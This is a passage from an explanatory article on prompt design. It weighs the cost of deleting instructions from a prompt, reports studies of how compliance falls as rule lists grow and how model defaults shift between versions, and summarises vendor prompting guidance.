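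At these prices, the deletion saves money only if it causes fewer than three extra failures in 100,000 calls, and no affordable test can confirm that. Even the equivalence test with a 3-point margin needed about 670 complaints, or 1,340 summaries to score. At a minute each, scoring them would take about $890 of a manager's time, and the shorter prompt would take 62 years to save that much. A company that tolerates a 3-point loss to shorten its prompt also accepts up to 12 cents' worth of failures per call.

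Token costs matter more for agents with long prompts. An agent that sends a 5,000-token system prompt at each of 50 steps spends 75 cents on that prompt alone. Halving the prompt would save 37.5 cents per task. If a failure costs $4, that would offset a rise of about 9 percentage points in the failure rate from leaving instructions out. The real saving is usually smaller because providers often charge less for text they have stored from an earlier request, a discount that OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes.

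Applied to the earlier test on 200 complaints, the $4 figure gives these costs:

| Deleted | Omission effect | Cost of extra failures per call | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 1.0 points | 4 cents | −8 to 16 cents |
| Format | 17.0 points | 68 cents | 47 to 89 cents |
| Refund rule | 5.5 points | 22 cents | 7 to 37 cents |

The format and the refund rule should stay, and a missing refund probably costs the company more than $4. The role could help or hurt slightly. It would be worth deleting if it made the model worse at following the rest of the prompt, but not just to save its few tokens.

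### How instructions interfere with one another

Yang and colleagues tested this kind of interference with prompts that stated 1, 5, 10 or 19 of a task's 20 requirements. When a prompt stated only one, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met it 98.7 percent of the time on average, but with 19 stated, the rate fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama.

Some requirements conflicted. For example, making a product description easy to skim clashed with other formatting requirements. But large drops also occurred without an obvious conflict. GPT-4o's rate of using analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points, and Llama's rate of mentioning transportation options fell by 63.9 points. Yang and colleagues attribute these drops to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

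Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested newer models with much longer lists. Five models wrote short essays that had to satisfy between 10 and 160 rules. Every list included the same five rules: a word-count range, a set first word, a set closing sentence, a number of paragraphs and a ban on exclamation marks. The other rules required or prohibited particular words. A program checked every rule. The table shows the share of essays that satisfied all their rules, based on 160 essays per model at each list length.

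| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

With 120 or 160 rules, no essay from any model satisfied them all.

The decline is partly due to a longer list offering more chances to fail. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably as it did with ten rules, and independently of the others, about 60 percent of its essays would have satisfied all 80 rules ($0.938^8 \approx 0.60$). None did, so it must also have become less reliable on individual rules. The task may also have become harder because a short essay has limited room for required words.

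*Instruction Capacity* (2026) estimated the effect of list length separately from that of the checked rule's position, and found that each doubling of the list lowered the log-odds of compliance, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by about 0.43. For lists of 65 to 128 rules, the total decrease was about 2.8. If a model would follow a rule 98 percent of the time when it is the only rule, its log-odds of compliance are 3.9. Subtracting 2.8 leaves 1.1, a compliance rate of 75 percent.

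Even a small amount of interference can be worth more than the tokens. Suppose a prompt has 20 rules, and the model follows one of them 99.5 percent of the time when the prompt states it and 99.0 percent when it doesn't. By the estimate above, shortening the list from 20 rules to 19 would raise compliance with each of the others from 97.0 to about 97.1 percent. If the rules are independent, the share of outputs that meet all 20 changes from

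$$0.995 \times 0.970^{19} \approx 55.8\% \quad\text{to}\quad 0.990 \times 0.971^{19} \approx 56.6\%$$

If each failure costs $4, the gain of 0.8 points saves about 3 cents per call, more than 250 times the cost of 40 tokens. A tester who checked only the deleted rule would have recorded a loss of half a point.

Changing the layout is not a reliable alternative to shortening the list. Eliav tried Markdown, plain text, prose and a table, and compliance collapsed in all four formats. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user prompt changed average compliance at 160 rules by up to 8.7 points, but it helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth. Eliav recommends redesigning a prompt once it reaches about 40 instructions, for example by splitting the instructions across several requests or adding a separate checking step, but didn't test whether splitting works.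 The rules in the experiment were also unusually mechanical, so 40 is a rough warning level and not a limit for every prompt.

### Searching for the requirements worth stating

With 20 requirements, each either stated or left out, there are just over a million possible prompts ($2^{20}$). Yang and colleagues searched this space with a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, which tries a few combinations and then proposes new ones closer to those that scored well than to those that scored badly. Each search could try nine prompts. The score was the average rate at which outputs met all the requirements, stated or not, so leaving out a requirement lowered the score if the model then met it less often.

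They compared this search with COPRO, an existing optimizer that has a language model repeatedly rewrite the prompt and keeps the versions that score well. Standard COPRO used a general 1-to-10 score for how well outputs followed the prompt. A modified version, COPRO-R, used the same average over requirements as the search. Every method started from prompts stating 19 requirements, and the model was Llama 3.3.

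| Method | Code explanations | Travel advice | Product descriptions | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% | |
| Search over what to state | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% | +3.8 |
| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% | +2.2 |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% | +5.8 |

The search shortened the prompts by 41 to 45 percent according to the paper's text, or 43 to 51 percent according to its results table. Most of the improvement came from product descriptions, the task in which skimmability conflicted with other requirements. Scores on travel advice rose only 0.7 points, though those prompts also became much shorter.

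COPRO-R instead put the requirements in a more logical order and merged related ones, and only sometimes dropped any. This helped much more with code explanations, so some of the interference there apparently came from how the prompts presented the requirements, not just from how many there were.

The search dropped 52.8 percent of requirements overall and 77.0 percent of those about format, which models often meet by default. But a longer prompt did better on a website-building task that used a prompt shared by users of Cursor, a coding tool. The search removed 71.9 percent of that prompt's tokens and raised the average from 44.1 to 47.4 percent, while COPRO-R made the prompt about 50 percent longer and reached 53.5 percent.

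A company that uses such a search should first change the scoring. The average weights every requirement equally, so the search could drop the refund rule in exchange for small improvements in several stylistic preferences. Keeping the refund rule in every candidate prompt prevents this. A quick check on more than 20 questions can also show whether there is enough room for improvement to make a search worthwhile.

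### Defaults change when the model does

A set of instructions chosen for one model may be wrong for its successor. Yang and colleagues compared three 2024 versions of GPT-4o and, separately, Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3. Compliance with a requirement fell after an update in 22.9 percent of cases. It fell by more than 20 points for 5.9 percent of the requirements that the prompt left out, nearly twice the rate for stated ones.

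One of the largest changes came between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o. The newer version was 48 percent less likely to "produce skimmable outputs" when the prompt left out that instruction, and 14 percent less likely to mention customer support. A developer who relied on those defaults would have gotten worse product descriptions without changing the prompt.

If each omitted requirement has a 5.9 percent risk of falling by more than 20 points, and a prompt leaves out ten that change independently, there is about a 46 percent chance that at least one falls by that much. The models in this experiment are old, so the exact rate may not apply to newer ones, but defaults still shift between versions. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 as more concise than GPT-5.5 and says in *Using GPT-6* that GPT-6 Astra tends toward detailed responses with lists and tables. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus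 5 writes longer responses than earlier models and that Claude Fable 5.1 uses less formatting.

An instruction that currently has no effect can therefore be worth keeping as insurance. Suppose the company changes models twice a year, and leaving a requirement unstated adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a 20-point drop. If the company takes a month to notice, the expected loss per year is

$$2 \times 0.03 \times 0.20 \times 10{,}000 \times \$4 = \$480$$

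The 40 saved tokens are worth $14.40 a year. If the company notices within a day, the expected loss falls to about $16.

### A procedure for deciding

These considerations can be combined as follows:

1. Estimate the cost of a failure and set the largest tolerable loss before running the test. Give severe failures, such as a missing refund, their own limit.
2. Measure the omission effect against every requirement, including those that the prompt doesn't state. This captures any interference the instruction was causing.
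3. Keep the instruction if the confidence interval for the effect extends past the tolerable loss, or run a larger test.
4. If the loss is tolerable, delete the instruction only if there is something to gain. Usually that means better compliance with the other requirements. Token savings count only when they exceed the likely cost of extra failures.
5. Work out why the omission is harmless. If the user doesn't care about the property, a new model is unlikely to change that. If the model is supplying it by default, delete the instruction only if someone will check the default again.
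6. After several deletions, compare the final prompt with the original, in case the deleted instructions were masking one another.

### A routine for testing again

After deleting an instruction, the company should keep the requirement on its list and record how to check it. It should also save the deleted sentence, the exact model version and the measured effect, so someone can restore the sentence later. Yang and colleagues recommend checking the whole list in the background and, when the model changes, choosing again which requirements to state.

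An edit elsewhere in the prompt calls for the same check, because one instruction can make another unnecessary. A change to the output schema or to the software that passes the prompt to the model also calls for it. If the company starts receiving a new kind of complaint, the test set may need new cases.

When a new model arrives, the tester can run the unchanged prompt on both models with the same complaints and compare the results for each requirement. If the new model meets an unstated requirement less well, the tester can first try restoring its instruction. If an instruction still in the prompt now seems unnecessary, the tester can repeat the omission test. It is also sensible to save the old model's outputs, since the provider may retire that model before the comparison is finished.

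A small test can catch a large drop like the one in skimmability. With 50 complaints to which a requirement applies, a 20-point drop has about a 95 percent chance of producing at least six new failures, the minimum for significance under McNemar's test when no results improve. Older slides from Google recommend 200 to 500 examples for stable results. If 7 percent of results change between runs and the true effect is zero, 200 examples are enough to establish equivalence within about 5.5 points, and 500 within about 3.5.

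Automating the routine makes it more dependable. OpenAI's *Prompting* advises developers to keep prompts in versioned code and to run tests and evaluation checks as part of deploying software. Those checks run only when the company changes something itself, so it also needs to run the same small test on a schedule to catch changes on the provider's side. When 20 requirements are each tested at the 5 percent level, a run may produce about one false alarm, so the tester should repeat any apparent drop on fresh complaints before editing the prompt.

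### What developers currently recommend

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each recommend leaving some things out of prompts and stating others explicitly. The table draws on their guides to particular models, including Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, and on two general guides, one from Anthropic and one from Google. The Google guide, *Prompt design strategies*, doesn't mention a specific Gemini version.

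| Guidance for | Leave out or remove | State explicitly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Repeated instructions and examples, irrelevant tools | Background, firm constraints, limits on authority, criteria for success |
| GPT-6 | Unclear or conflicting instructions in files the model can read | Writing style, structure, how independently to work |
| Claude models | Instructions that newer models no longer need | Output format, constraints, the reason for a request |
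| Gemini models | Instructions that the examples already make clear | Constraints, response format, background, examples |

The case for shorter prompts is strongest in coding. In a sample of its internal tests of coding agents, OpenAI found that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent and cut total tokens by 41 to 66 percent. It presents these figures as a rough guide and advises developers to remove one group of instructions at a time and rerun the same tests after each removal. Testing one change at a time can miss masking, where one instruction hides the effect of another.

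Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports a larger cut. Anthropic removed over 80 percent of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This is good evidence that much of the prompt had become unnecessary for those tasks. It is weaker evidence about requirements that coding evaluations may not check, such as how many comments a user wants. Anthropic also doesn't report how small a loss its evaluations could have detected.

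Anthropic also moved instructions on code review and verification out of the prompt and into separate files that the model opens when it needs them. It replaced a strict rule against most code comments with a request to match the style of the surrounding code. The old rule sometimes conflicted with users' instructions about documentation, and the new one lets the model get the missing detail from the code.

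The developers agree less about examples. Google recommends always including them. Anthropic found that examples of how to use a tool made its newest models explore fewer possibilities, but its general guide still calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. The two Anthropic statements are compatible, because an agent may benefit from finding its own way to use a tool, while examples are useful when a company wants every complaint summary to look the same.

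Advice on length also changes with the model. Tom's Guide's *You're prompting Gemini 3 wrong according to Google's new user guide* quotes Google's recommendation to use concise prompts with direct instructions for Gemini 3. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI cautions that an old instruction such as "Be concise" can make responses too short. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better but is also more sensitive to stray ones. For that model, OpenAI strongly recommends checking every instruction file it can read. A company moving its complaint prompt from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra might therefore have to restore a length limit it had deleted months before.
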